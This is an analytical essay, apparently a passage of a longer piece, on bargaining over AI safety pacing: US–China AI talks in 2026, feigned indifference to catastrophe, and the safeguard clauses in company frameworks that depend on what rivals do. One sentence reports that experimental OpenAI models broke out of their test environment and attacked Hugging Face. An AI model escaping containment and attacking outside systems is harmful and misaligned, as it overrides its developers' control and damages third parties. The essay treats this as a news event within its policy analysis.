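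A side may take this risk to try to get a larger share. If both sides were certain to keep any deal they signed, claiming a cost of zero would raise its share from 50 to 65 percent. But if the rival might decide that pacing won't hold and race instead, the claim is worth making only if the chance of the rival racing is below about 25 percent.

A more modest claim is safer. A side with a catastrophe cost of 1.4 would need 58 percent of the prize to prefer pacing to racing alone, and its rival, with a cost of 3, would need 42 percent. These shares add up to the whole prize, so a side that claims a cost of 1.4 could get 58 percent under a deal that both sides still seem willing to keep. If it claims a lower cost, the shares the two sides seem to need add up to more than the prize, and no division looks stable without outside enforcement.

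Fudenberg and Koh's July model addresses a question similar to how much suspicion it would take to destroy a pause. In the model, two firms can each stop for good, but each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, and each fears that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If they trust each other too little, they always race until disaster strikes. With more trust, they may either stop at once or race. With still more, two rational firms become unlikely to race forever.

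In the main example, two firms are certain to race only if each thinks the other is less than about 9 percent likely to be rational, so a firm would have to seem very reckless to ruin the deal. This assumes that a firm takes two units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If each firm thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

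But disaster in that example comes quickly and the firms are patient, so they gain a lot by stopping. If the hazard is 40 percent lower and the firms discount future profits three times as heavily, then by the same formulas they are certain to race unless each thinks the other is at least 64 percent likely to be rational. A reputation for indifference that was harmless in the first case could then make a pause impossible.

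When a lone racer is much less dangerous than two, as in the lower half of the table, the sides are playing chicken. Each would like to race while the other paces, but does better to pace if the other is going to race. A side that seems unafraid can now win. Its rival expects it to race, so the rival paces and gets 0.17 instead of 0.06, while the side that seemed unafraid gets 0.76. If both sides try this and neither paces, they get 0.06 each.

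In this example, the rival backs down only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe when one side races alone is below about 4.4 percent. Between about 4.4 and 7.9 percent, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Above that range, it is stable for both sides to pace or for both to race.

The game of Chicken doesn't arise in Roussel and colleagues' examples. The danger there comes from whichever state wins, so once one state races, most of the danger already exists, and a rival that pauses in response makes its own defeat more likely. Looking determined to race therefore can't make a rival pause unless the rival is so afraid of the danger that it would pause anyway. For equal rivals in the first row of the earlier table, that means a C above 8.9.

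Real AI development could still resemble chicken, because a racer with no competitor close behind has time to test its systems. But a racer that looks indifferent to catastrophe seems unlikely to use that time for testing. Pretending to be indifferent therefore makes its threat to race convincing, but also makes the rival more worried about letting it race alone. To win at chicken, a party would have to look determined to race but careful about how it races.

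Tan's saviour premium makes this problem worse if the rival is frightened and trusts its own safety work. Suppose D is 360 and the rival at first gives each side's system a 90 percent chance of being safe. If the other side's apparent indifference lowers the rival's estimate for that side's system to 87 percent, the rival would rather deploy first than second, even if its own system were worth nothing to it.

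## Are governments and AI companies playing down danger to gain leverage?

On September 14, 2026, ten days before receiving Xi Jinping at the White House, President Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. He may have wanted to seem unafraid in negotiations, but he may also have doubted the danger, or wanted to help his side in an election or protect an investment boom.

### What would count as evidence

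The best evidence of feigned indifference would be a leader sounding more worried in private than in public. An official's admission that showing concern weakens a country's bargaining position would also be evidence. The timing of public statements is weaker evidence, because summits, elections and market scares often fall close together.

| Explanation | Private view of the danger | When the leader plays it down | Main audience |
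|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | More worried than in public | Before and during talks, until the deal is signed | The rival |
| Sincere doubt | Same as in public | At any time | Anyone |
| Domestic politics | Could be either | Around elections and scandals | Voters and opponents |
| Commercial interest | Could be either | When investment or share prices are at risk | Investors, customers and regulators |

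Several of these motives can operate at once. Leaders' private views also seldom become public, so the lack of a leaked confession proves little.

Playing down a danger is different from refusing to slow down. A government or company can say openly that AI might kill everyone and still race, because it expects its rival to race. The previous section discusses that problem.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

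American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions, as Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024). Later that year the two governments agreed that a human would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years.

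When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to start a new AI dialogue, which took four months to begin. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

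Experimental OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. On September 12 Dario Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing, and two days later Trump responded with six social media posts. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that Trump compared the fear of an AI takeover to the "Global Warming Scam" and said the United States must not lose the race with China.

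Six days after those posts, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

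On September 24 Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Hours later Xi, standing next to Trump, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that by the end of Xi's visit the two countries had agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

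Trump sounded softer in early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that there had been technical-level conversations but nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

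Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Trump spoke against global AI rules there, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not undertake major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

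The November round of the dialogue itself is harder to trace. The governments had announced no separate date for it by November 17, and a week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese financial publication, still described it as due that month. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the agreed incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert.

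### Was "hoax" a bargaining position?

Two facts support the bargaining explanation. Trump dismissed the danger shortly before a summit, and the American government was more willing to discuss it with China than his posts suggested. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy don't fully match.

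But the diplomacy was fairly public. Chinese officials heard the alert proposal at the New York meeting, and Bessent described it to reporters afterward. If the posts were meant to convince Beijing that Washington was unconcerned, Trump's own Treasury secretary was undermining that message.

The two men were also talking about different dangers. Trump denied that AI would take over the world, while Bessent wanted to keep models away from non-state actors and prevent either government from misreading an incident. Someone can think an AI takeover is absurd and still want a hotline to Beijing in case a runaway program disables a power grid. A private admission by Trump that a takeover was possible would therefore be much stronger evidence of playing down danger than the difference between the two men's statements.

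The timing fits domestic politics at least as well. The posts came two days after Amodei's essay, as share prices were falling and with the midterm elections less than two months away. Trump had also opposed AI rules long before the talks. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025. That was more than a year and a half before Xi's visit.

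The timing of Trump's softer comments on AI doesn't fit a bluff. If he had been playing down the danger to gain leverage over China, he should have kept doing so until a deal was signed, but he said before the Shenzhen meeting that he didn't mind guardrails. By then, voters' worries about AI had become a political liability, which gave him a reason to soften his position regardless of what China thought.

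In the posts, Trump mostly targeted Americans. He accused Democrats of stoking panic, called opponents of AI traitors, and mocked Amodei for posing as a "perfect little angel". In *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Axios' Zachary Basu attributes Trump's enthusiasm for AI to a booming stock market, data centre construction, technology leaders competing for the president's attention and the prospect of beating China. Basu thinks Trump now sees the AI boom as a personal achievement and the safety campaign as an attempt to take it away.

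Commercial interests encouraged this view. On the day of the posts, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, during a live interview, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed. Nvidia sells chips that would be less valuable in a slowdown. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had already blamed the warnings on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". None of this shows what Trump privately believes, but he could easily come to agree with the people around him who say the danger is invented.

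Trump's claim that China shared the American position is also hard to explain as a bargaining tactic. In the catastrophe model, a party gets a larger share by seeming less afraid than its rival. Announcing that both sides are equally unafraid would at best get it an even split.

Trump's complaint that only China was happy about the campaign against AI is the nearest thing to an admission that concern weakens the American bargaining position. In September Trump also said that preserving American leadership was a reason not to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both claims are about the disadvantages of restrictions, and they don't imply that a government would get worse terms from China by admitting that it was afraid.

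### Leverage from being ahead

Bessent instead seems to attribute American leverage to the country's lead over China. Speaking to CNBC during the Beijing summit in May, he doubted that the two sides would be having the same discussions "if they were this far ahead of us". The news site Domino Theory reports the remark and notes that he didn't say how much of the lead depended on export controls.

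In the catastrophe model, being ahead improves a party's no-deal outcome. Suppose again that a deal removes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If one side expects 50 percent of the prize from a race that ends well, instead of 40 percent, its share under a deal rises by 4.5 percentage points. Lowering its catastrophe cost by 1 would raise its share by 5 points, so a fairly small improvement in its prospects helps it about as much as a large reduction in its fear.

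A side with a big lead can get the larger share even if it fears catastrophe much more. Suppose the United States has a catastrophe cost of 3 and China has a cost of 1, but the United States expects 0.6 of the prize from a safe race and China expects only 0.2. The United States still gets 58 percent.

A government in this position has little need to pretend there is no danger, because boasting about its chips and models would serve it nearly as well, and the rival can check the boast. Trump did plenty of boasting too. On the day of the hoax claims, he posted that the United States was "leading China, and all others". That makes more sense as a bargaining move than the word "hoax" does, though it was also an obvious thing to tell voters.

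### Does Beijing charge for safety?

Chris McGuire thinks China treats American interest in safety talks as a chance to win concessions. He led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (McGuire), written before the Beijing summit, he argues that China worries mainly about falling further behind and wants a dialogue because it might bring access to American technology.

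McGuire's main evidence is the Geneva meeting. By his account, the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most serious shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. In their view, the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to the United States.

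If McGuire is right, showing concern about AI does weaken a government's bargaining position. A government that badly wants a safety agreement invites its counterpart to ask for chips in return, even if the counterpart wants the same agreement. O'Connor and Carnevale saw this tactic in their laboratory negotiations.

The Geneva talks are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Both delegations brought grievances, and the Chinese summary acknowledged that AI poses risks as well as opportunities. McGuire also served in the administration whose approach he is defending. The nuclear agreement that followed didn't require the United States to relax its chip controls, though McGuire replies that nuclear weapons are probably a special case. He saw no other military capability for which the two countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

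Events since then have partly contradicted McGuire. According to Roytburg, loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. China still agreed to an incident channel in talks that excluded the controls. In November, days after Washington tightened the controls, Xi reached an understanding on military AI that, by Bessent's account, went beyond nuclear weapons.

China gave up very little in those agreements, however. An alert channel doesn't slow AI development, and a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is hard to check. McGuire predicted that China would resist limits on its ability to catch up, but that prediction is untested because the published agreements contain no such limits.

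### What Beijing says it fears

Chinese officials have not generally played down the danger to look tough. Before the Beijing summit, the ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, urged both sides to "check brakes before setting off". The official *People's Daily* described AI safety as a shared challenge. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

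On the simplest reading of the catastrophe model, China is making a mistake by emphasising safety, but it has reasons to do so. It is behind the US, so a limit on both countries' capabilities could suit it, as *Plan A* predicted. It is also courting developing countries. In July it launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries, and talk of human control lets it look more responsible than Washington.

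Beijing's tone changes when safety proposals come with restrictions on China. When Amodei's essay proposed cooperation alongside continued chip limits, the Chinese foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) also quotes the state newspaper *Global Times*, which called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

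Some Chinese scholars make a more careful version of this objection. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting and methods for testing models. But she says China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States alone had defined. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

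Cai's concern is reasonable, because an inspection that makes a pause believable can also reveal what a rival is building. But a government could use the same argument to refuse almost any inspection. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes narrow projects instead, such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on safety testing. If China refused even those when they were reciprocal and revealed no secrets, the containment argument would look like a pretext.

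China also fears American AI itself. A day after Amodei's essay appeared, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable hacking models. Fear of a rival affects bargaining differently from fear of a shared catastrophe. A country that expects to suffer under American dominance faces a worse outcome if there is no deal, but it may think a joint slowdown would make that dominance permanent.

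### Trading chips for safety

These disagreements lead to opposite advice about chips. McGuire wants a narrow dialogue that leaves out export controls, combined with "maximum pressure" to tighten them. He estimates that China is eight months behind and that closing loopholes in the controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He argues that if American AI threatened China's security, China would see even modest limits on the United States as worth negotiating for.

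In bargaining terms, McGuire wants to worsen China's no-deal outcome, which would give the United States a larger share. The plan doesn't depend on either side hiding its fear of catastrophe. Its weak point is enforcement. McGuire says any agreement today would be impossible to verify, but he expects China to comply later because superior American models would help catch cheating. He doesn't explain in detail how they would do that.

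Sebastian Mallaby, also at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. He calls them "an act of aggression" and points out that they didn't stop China from building powerful AI. If the controls achieve little, the United States could give them up without losing much and get a safer world in return.

The case for Mallaby's trade depends largely on how much the chips matter. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms, and Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls their biggest constraint. A concession that China values this highly could secure a lot of safety in return, but it would also help a competitor catch up.

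The race could become more dangerous if Chinese models catch up. Anthropic argued in a policy memo in May that companies in both countries would then release products sooner and test them less, and that both governments would hesitate to regulate. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objects that the memo doesn't explain how deeper safety cooperation would survive "sharper competitive denial". He argues that presenting Chinese progress as theft makes technical talks harder.

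Both effects are plausible. A longer lead gives American companies time for testing, if they use it that way, but a hostile campaign to extend the lead may persuade China that safety talks are a trap. The agreements of autumn 2026 are some evidence that modest talks can survive tighter controls, but we can't infer from them whether inspections or limits on training would.

### Clauses that depend on a rival

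The large AI companies publish frameworks that set out the safeguards they require as their models become more dangerous. Some of these frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor doesn't have comparable ones. Such a clause could be a threat meant to pressure competitors to maintain comparable safeguards, or it could protect the company from being the only one burdened by them.

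Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

The clause is a weak threat, because OpenAI has promised that its response to a competitor cutting safeguards would add little danger and never go as far as the competitor had. It makes more sense as self-protection. If a dangerous system is already available, OpenAI's restrictions would burden its customers while making the public only slightly safer.

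The catastrophe model shows why even a frightened company might want this exception. A precaution that required giving up 0.06 of the prize and removed 5 percentage points of danger was worth 0.17 to a party with a catastrophe cost of 3. If a competitor's system has already created most of the danger, so that the precaution removes only 1 point, it is worth 0.034. The company would then need a catastrophe cost above 5.6 to keep the precaution, so it can drop it while fearing catastrophe as much as before.

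The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to a bargaining position. It says that some safeguards greatly benefit society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, and that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others do. That resembles an offer to cooperate with anyone who cooperates in return. Such an offer works best when others know exactly what would satisfy it, but the framework doesn't specify which companies must adopt the safeguards or by when.

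Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar exception. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

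These documents openly describe the danger, which a company feigning indifference would hide. They are better evidence for the racing problem, in which each company hesitates to be the only one paying for safety, than for the bargaining disadvantage in the 1981 theorem. The clauses can still do harm, because each company judges for itself whether a rival has fallen short and has a commercial reason to conclude that one has. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the other developer, which limits how far its standards could fall in response to any one competitor, but they could still fall a long way if that competitor were very careless.

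### Companies that admit they are afraid

The response to Amodei's call for pacing suggests that AI companies are not hiding their fear from one another. If they were, their leaders would probably have ignored or ridiculed it, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed it the same day, as Murphy reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

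OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan were among those who signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Pachocki later wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Sloan (2026) quotes this passage in *Pacing consensus* as a sign of how far opinion in the industry had shifted.

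Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. A company worried about looking weak would have good reason not to tell its competitors about these slowdowns.

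This is strong evidence that the leading companies aren't feigning indifference. Their executives revealed their concern to their closest rivals before they had any agreement, and the rivals admitted similar concern instead of demanding concessions. If appearing frightened seriously weakens a company in bargaining with its rivals, these executives either didn't notice or thought the danger mattered more.

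One reason may be that they wanted governments to set the terms. A company negotiating alone with a competitor might lose by seeming too eager for a slowdown, but emphasizing the danger helps when it asks a regulator to slow everyone equally. The proposed rules could also suit the largest companies, because well-funded developers can most easily carry out extensive testing and verification.

The industry was not unanimous. Huang called the risks overblown, and Roytburg reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also disagreed with the calls for new controls. Commercial interest or honest disagreement could explain both positions. Neither man was obviously in a negotiation where seeming unafraid would have won him better terms.

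Some staff went further than their leaders. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the July statement, compared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". According to Axios, Gao said survival depended on coordinating to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and another signatory, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

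Gao and Schulman spoke openly about the danger, and Amodei and Altman acknowledged it too, so alarm among employees doesn't show that their companies are playing it down to gain leverage. The larger gap is that the companies warn about AI while they keep building it, and competition can explain that without any bluffing.

### How much bargaining explains

Bargaining explains the content of the US–China agreements better than it explains what leaders say about AI. The two governments agreed on an alert channel and a principle about military decisions, which each could accept while giving up little. They left out chips, which are obviously valuable to both. Neither government asked the other for a slowdown, so neither had to reveal how much it would give up to get one.

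Little of Trump's rhetoric is probably indifference feigned for leverage. Domestic politics, commercial interests and sincere doubt explain whom it targets, how long he has used it and why it softened in November. The bargaining explanation fits only its timing near the September summit. The companies' open calls to slow down suggest that they aren't playing down the danger either. The strongest evidence that a government is hiding an interest in safety is McGuire's account of Beijing, which rests mainly on one meeting in 2024 and on China's record in arms control.

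However, a leader can gain from seeming unafraid without bluffing. The theorem concerns the preferences a rival believes it is facing, whatever their source. If Chinese negotiators think Trump sincerely regards a takeover as a fantasy, they have less reason to expect the United States to make concessions for protection against one. Trump may also fit the pattern McManus expects to be useful, in which a leader is indifferent about one issue but weighs the downsides on others.

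That advantage would be hard to detect in the results. China got no relief on chips, but the United States also had tariffs to bargain with and a large lead in computing power, and Greer had said that chip controls were excluded from the AI talks. Any of these could have produced the same terms.

Sincere doubt about the dangers of AI is worse than a bluff, because a bluffing president would still take precautions at home. The American record is mixed. Trump waited more than 16 months after revoking Biden's order before issuing a fuller one of his own, but his administration also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. The administration evidently takes some dangers from AI seriously, but it is less clear whether it would act on a warning that a model was escaping human control, since the president has told the public that such warnings are a hoax.

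## Can a party show caution without paying for it?

A party has a reason to hide its fear of catastrophe only if its share of a deal depends on how afraid it seems. Rivals could weaken that link, for example by agreeing in advance on how to split the gains, or by keeping safety talks separate from disputes over chips. However, the bolder party benefits from the link and would have to agree to give it up.

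### A split that ignores fear

In the example, racing carried a 10 percent danger of catastrophe, a deal was safe, and the parties' losses from catastrophe were 3 and 1. The more fearful party got 40 percent of the prize. If the parties had already committed to an even split, it would get 50 percent whatever it said about its fear.

A fixed split can also allow deals that bluffing would prevent. In the earlier case where both parties were optimistic about the race and hid their fear, no deal looked worthwhile. With a fixed even split, each party only has to accept or refuse. Accepting is better for both, since each values racing at less than half the prize.

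The bolder party can object that an even split ignores its strength as well as its tolerance for risk. Suppose it is ahead and expects 70 percent of the prize if the race ends safely, while its rival expects 30 percent. Racing is then worth 0.53 to it, so it refuses an even split, although both would gain from a 70–30 one. A published formula could account for strength by dividing the gains in proportion to something inspectors can measure, such as computing power. But each side would then have a reason to build more data centres before the inspection.

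Even splits are familiar, and almost all pairs in the Maastricht experiment chose one when the prize was certain. Rasmusen suggests that similar parties might settle on an even split because whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks break down, and so has less incentive to be tough.

AI developers are more likely to agree on a common limit than on a division of profits. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits that no developer would cross until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One limit would be on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses progress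 made outside initial training. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game it. For instance, a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and would presumably predict ordinary text badly.

Another option is to cap the share of computing power that each company uses to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

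The two limits favour different companies, although neither depends on how frightened a company is. A perplexity limit stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. Under a percentage cap, a company with twice the computing power can still do twice the research. The companies would have to bargain over which limit to adopt, and one desperate for any limit might accept the one that suited its rival.

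### Dividing the gains in small steps

Risk-averse bargainers are weaker because they fear ending up with nothing, so letting them keep something early helps. Suppose the square-root bargainer and a risk-neutral opponent divide 50 of their 100 units first and the other 50 later. In the first round, the cautious party gets the usual third, or 16.7 units. Both parties keep their first-round shares if the second round fails, which would leave the cautious party with 16.7 units and its opponent with 33.3. Nash's solution now gives the cautious party 22.6 of the remaining 50 units, for a total of 39.3.

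| Number of equal rounds | Cautious party's total, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 |
| 10 | 46.8 |
| 100 | 49.5 |

Any smooth utility curve is almost straight over a small enough step, so once the cautious party has a few units, it bargains over the next few almost as a risk-neutral party would. The same is true of any two risk-averse parties with smooth utility curves. As the rounds get smaller, their attitudes to risk become almost irrelevant and the split approaches one half. Adding rounds never hurts the more risk-averse party, provided that getting richer doesn't make its opponent more averse to a gamble of a given size.

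These totals assume that the parties consider what they have already won but don't look ahead. If they do look ahead, and a breakdown in the first round would end the whole negotiation, then all 100 units are at stake in that round. The bold party can then insist on about 39 of the first 50, and the cautious party ends up with 33.3 in total, the same as in a single round. If the second round would go ahead anyway, the cautious party gets 39.3 whether or not the parties look ahead. Small steps therefore protect a cautious party only if one step can fail without cancelling the rest.

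Bargaining in small steps also doesn't offset the effect of a difference in catastrophe costs. Suppose the parties remove the 10 percent danger one percentage point at a time and divide a tenth of the prize at each step. Each point of safety is still worth more to the party with a catastrophe cost of 3, so that party concedes a little each time and ends up with 40 percent of the prize, as before.

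Some of the gains from AI are easy to divide into steps. A government can approve chip sales every quarter, and two companies can renew a waiting period every 60 days. But a decisive lead over a rival can't be divided this way. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, and a government that believes this will think the early rounds are worth little compared with the last. Safety gains are also hard to keep, since a party that slows down for three months may lose much of the benefit if its rival then races.

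### Keeping safety apart from trade

If negotiators discuss only safety, the calmer side can't ask for chips in return for agreeing to a safety measure. This spares the frightened side that concession when the measure is cheap enough for both sides to want it anyway, but it can prevent a deal when the calmer side would agree only if it got something in return.

Suppose a slowdown would remove a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and each side expects 0.4 of the prize if there is no catastrophe. The extra safety is worth 0.34 to a side that values catastrophe at −3 and 0.14 to a side that values it at −1. The table shows what each side gains, depending on how much of the prize it loses through the slowdown. In the cases with bargaining chips, the sides divide the total gain equally, as Nash's solution requires, and the chips add no danger.

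| Cost of the slowdown to each side | What they negotiate | More fearful side's gain | Calmer side's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Safety only | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | Safety and chips | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | Safety only | No deal | No deal |
| 0.2 | Safety and chips | 0.04 | 0.04 |

When the talks also cover chips, the fearful side hands over chips worth 0.10 whether slowing down is a small sacrifice or a large one. If the sacrifice is small, the fearful side gives up the chips only because of its fear, and would have kept them if the slowdown had been negotiated separately. If the sacrifice is large, the calmer side won't sign without the chips.

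In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) argues for separation because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". She wants each government to learn enough about the other's fears, and what it is doing about them, that neither can use suspicion as an excuse to speed up. She also thinks Washington must persuade Beijing that the talks aren't another way to hold China back.

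*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) goes further and proposes regular meetings between technical experts from both governments, with no negotiation at all. The experts would compare how they test models and keep them under control. They would not discuss export controls, open-source policy or Chinese access to American models. Neither side would adopt a safeguard only because the other had agreed to it. The paper's example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which each country made because it already thought that humans should control those weapons.

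*AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street, also favours talking but opposes signing any agreement, because a party that keeps an agreement may suffer if the other breaks it. When Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934, the remaining members had planned their navies around limits Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. R Street thinks compliance is even harder to check with AI, because AI has no measure equivalent to a battleship's tonnage.

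All three proposals would let a government admit that it is worried without weakening its bargaining position. But under MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal or R Street's, each government would take only the precautions it already thought worth taking alone, so a slowdown that makes sense only if both sides join in would never happen. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this for now, and think that limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

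A laboratory study of bargaining over several issues supports the objection to separate talks. Khanna, Bochet and Siegenthaler (2022) found that good agreements depended critically on letting people make deals on bundles of issues. Their participants were trading, and such a game has no obvious counterpart to the risk that a government will use safety as a pretext for containment. Even so, the finding fits the American and Chinese talks, which excluded chips and produced only measures that required little of either side.

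It is also hard to keep the AI talks separate from the trade talks when the same people handle both. R Street objects to the US Treasury leading the AI talks because the Treasury is used to negotiating tariffs and may want a signed agreement to show for its efforts. Bessent and He Lifeng also run the trade talks, and each would find it hard to disregard what the other had admitted in an earlier meeting.

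### Slowing down only if the rival does

A frightened party can offer to slow down on condition that its rival does the same and lets inspectors check. This is safer than slowing down first, because the condition is meant to keep the party from slowing down alone. In the earlier example where a lone racer was as dangerous as two, a side for which catastrophe meant a loss of 3 got 0.50 if both sides slowed down but −0.12 if only it did.

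The offer also reveals little about how frightened the party is. It would make the same offer with a catastrophe cost of zero, because it would still get 0.50 if both sides paced and only 0.36 if both raced. The rival learns that the party prefers a joint slowdown to a race, but not how many chips it would hand over to get one.

The condition has to be believable, though. A rival can decline the offer and wait if it knows the party is frightened enough to slow down alone.

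The more tempting it is to cheat, the more inspection the deal needs. Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a secret racer early enough for the other side to race too. A party with a catastrophe cost of 3 has no reason to cheat even without inspectors, since racing alone would give it only 0.42. A party with a catastrophe cost of 1 will keep the deal if the chance of being caught is at least a third, and one with a cost of zero will keep it if the chance is at least about 61 percent. Parties therefore have a reason not to pretend to be indifferent, since a party that does may have to accept more intrusive inspection than an honest one.

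One party still has to act first. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) proposes that a leading AI company unilaterally stop developing more capable models, move staff to safety work and products, and resume if nobody follows. Lifland similarly recommends that the United States pause to show China that it is serious, and restart only if negotiations fail. Both plans expose the first mover to a limited loss.

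Irving argues that a promise to pause only after others do isn't necessarily easier to get from a company, even though it seems like less of a sacrifice. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had slowed down, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A fixed-length pause avoids this problem at the start, but the company faces the same judgment when it decides whether to resume.

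Anthropic has already slowed down unconditionally. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to a passage from Amodei's second essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei calls the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic is worried, since a company that only wanted to look cautious could have given up less. But a rival that expects more such delays has less reason to offer anything in exchange for one.

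A company loses less by giving up secrecy than by slowing down. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators before any other company agreed to, but left limits on the rate of progress to be coordinated. Evaluators don't slow Anthropic down much, and they would let it prove later that it was keeping to a joint slowdown. By November the evaluators had started work, and Amodei reported that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

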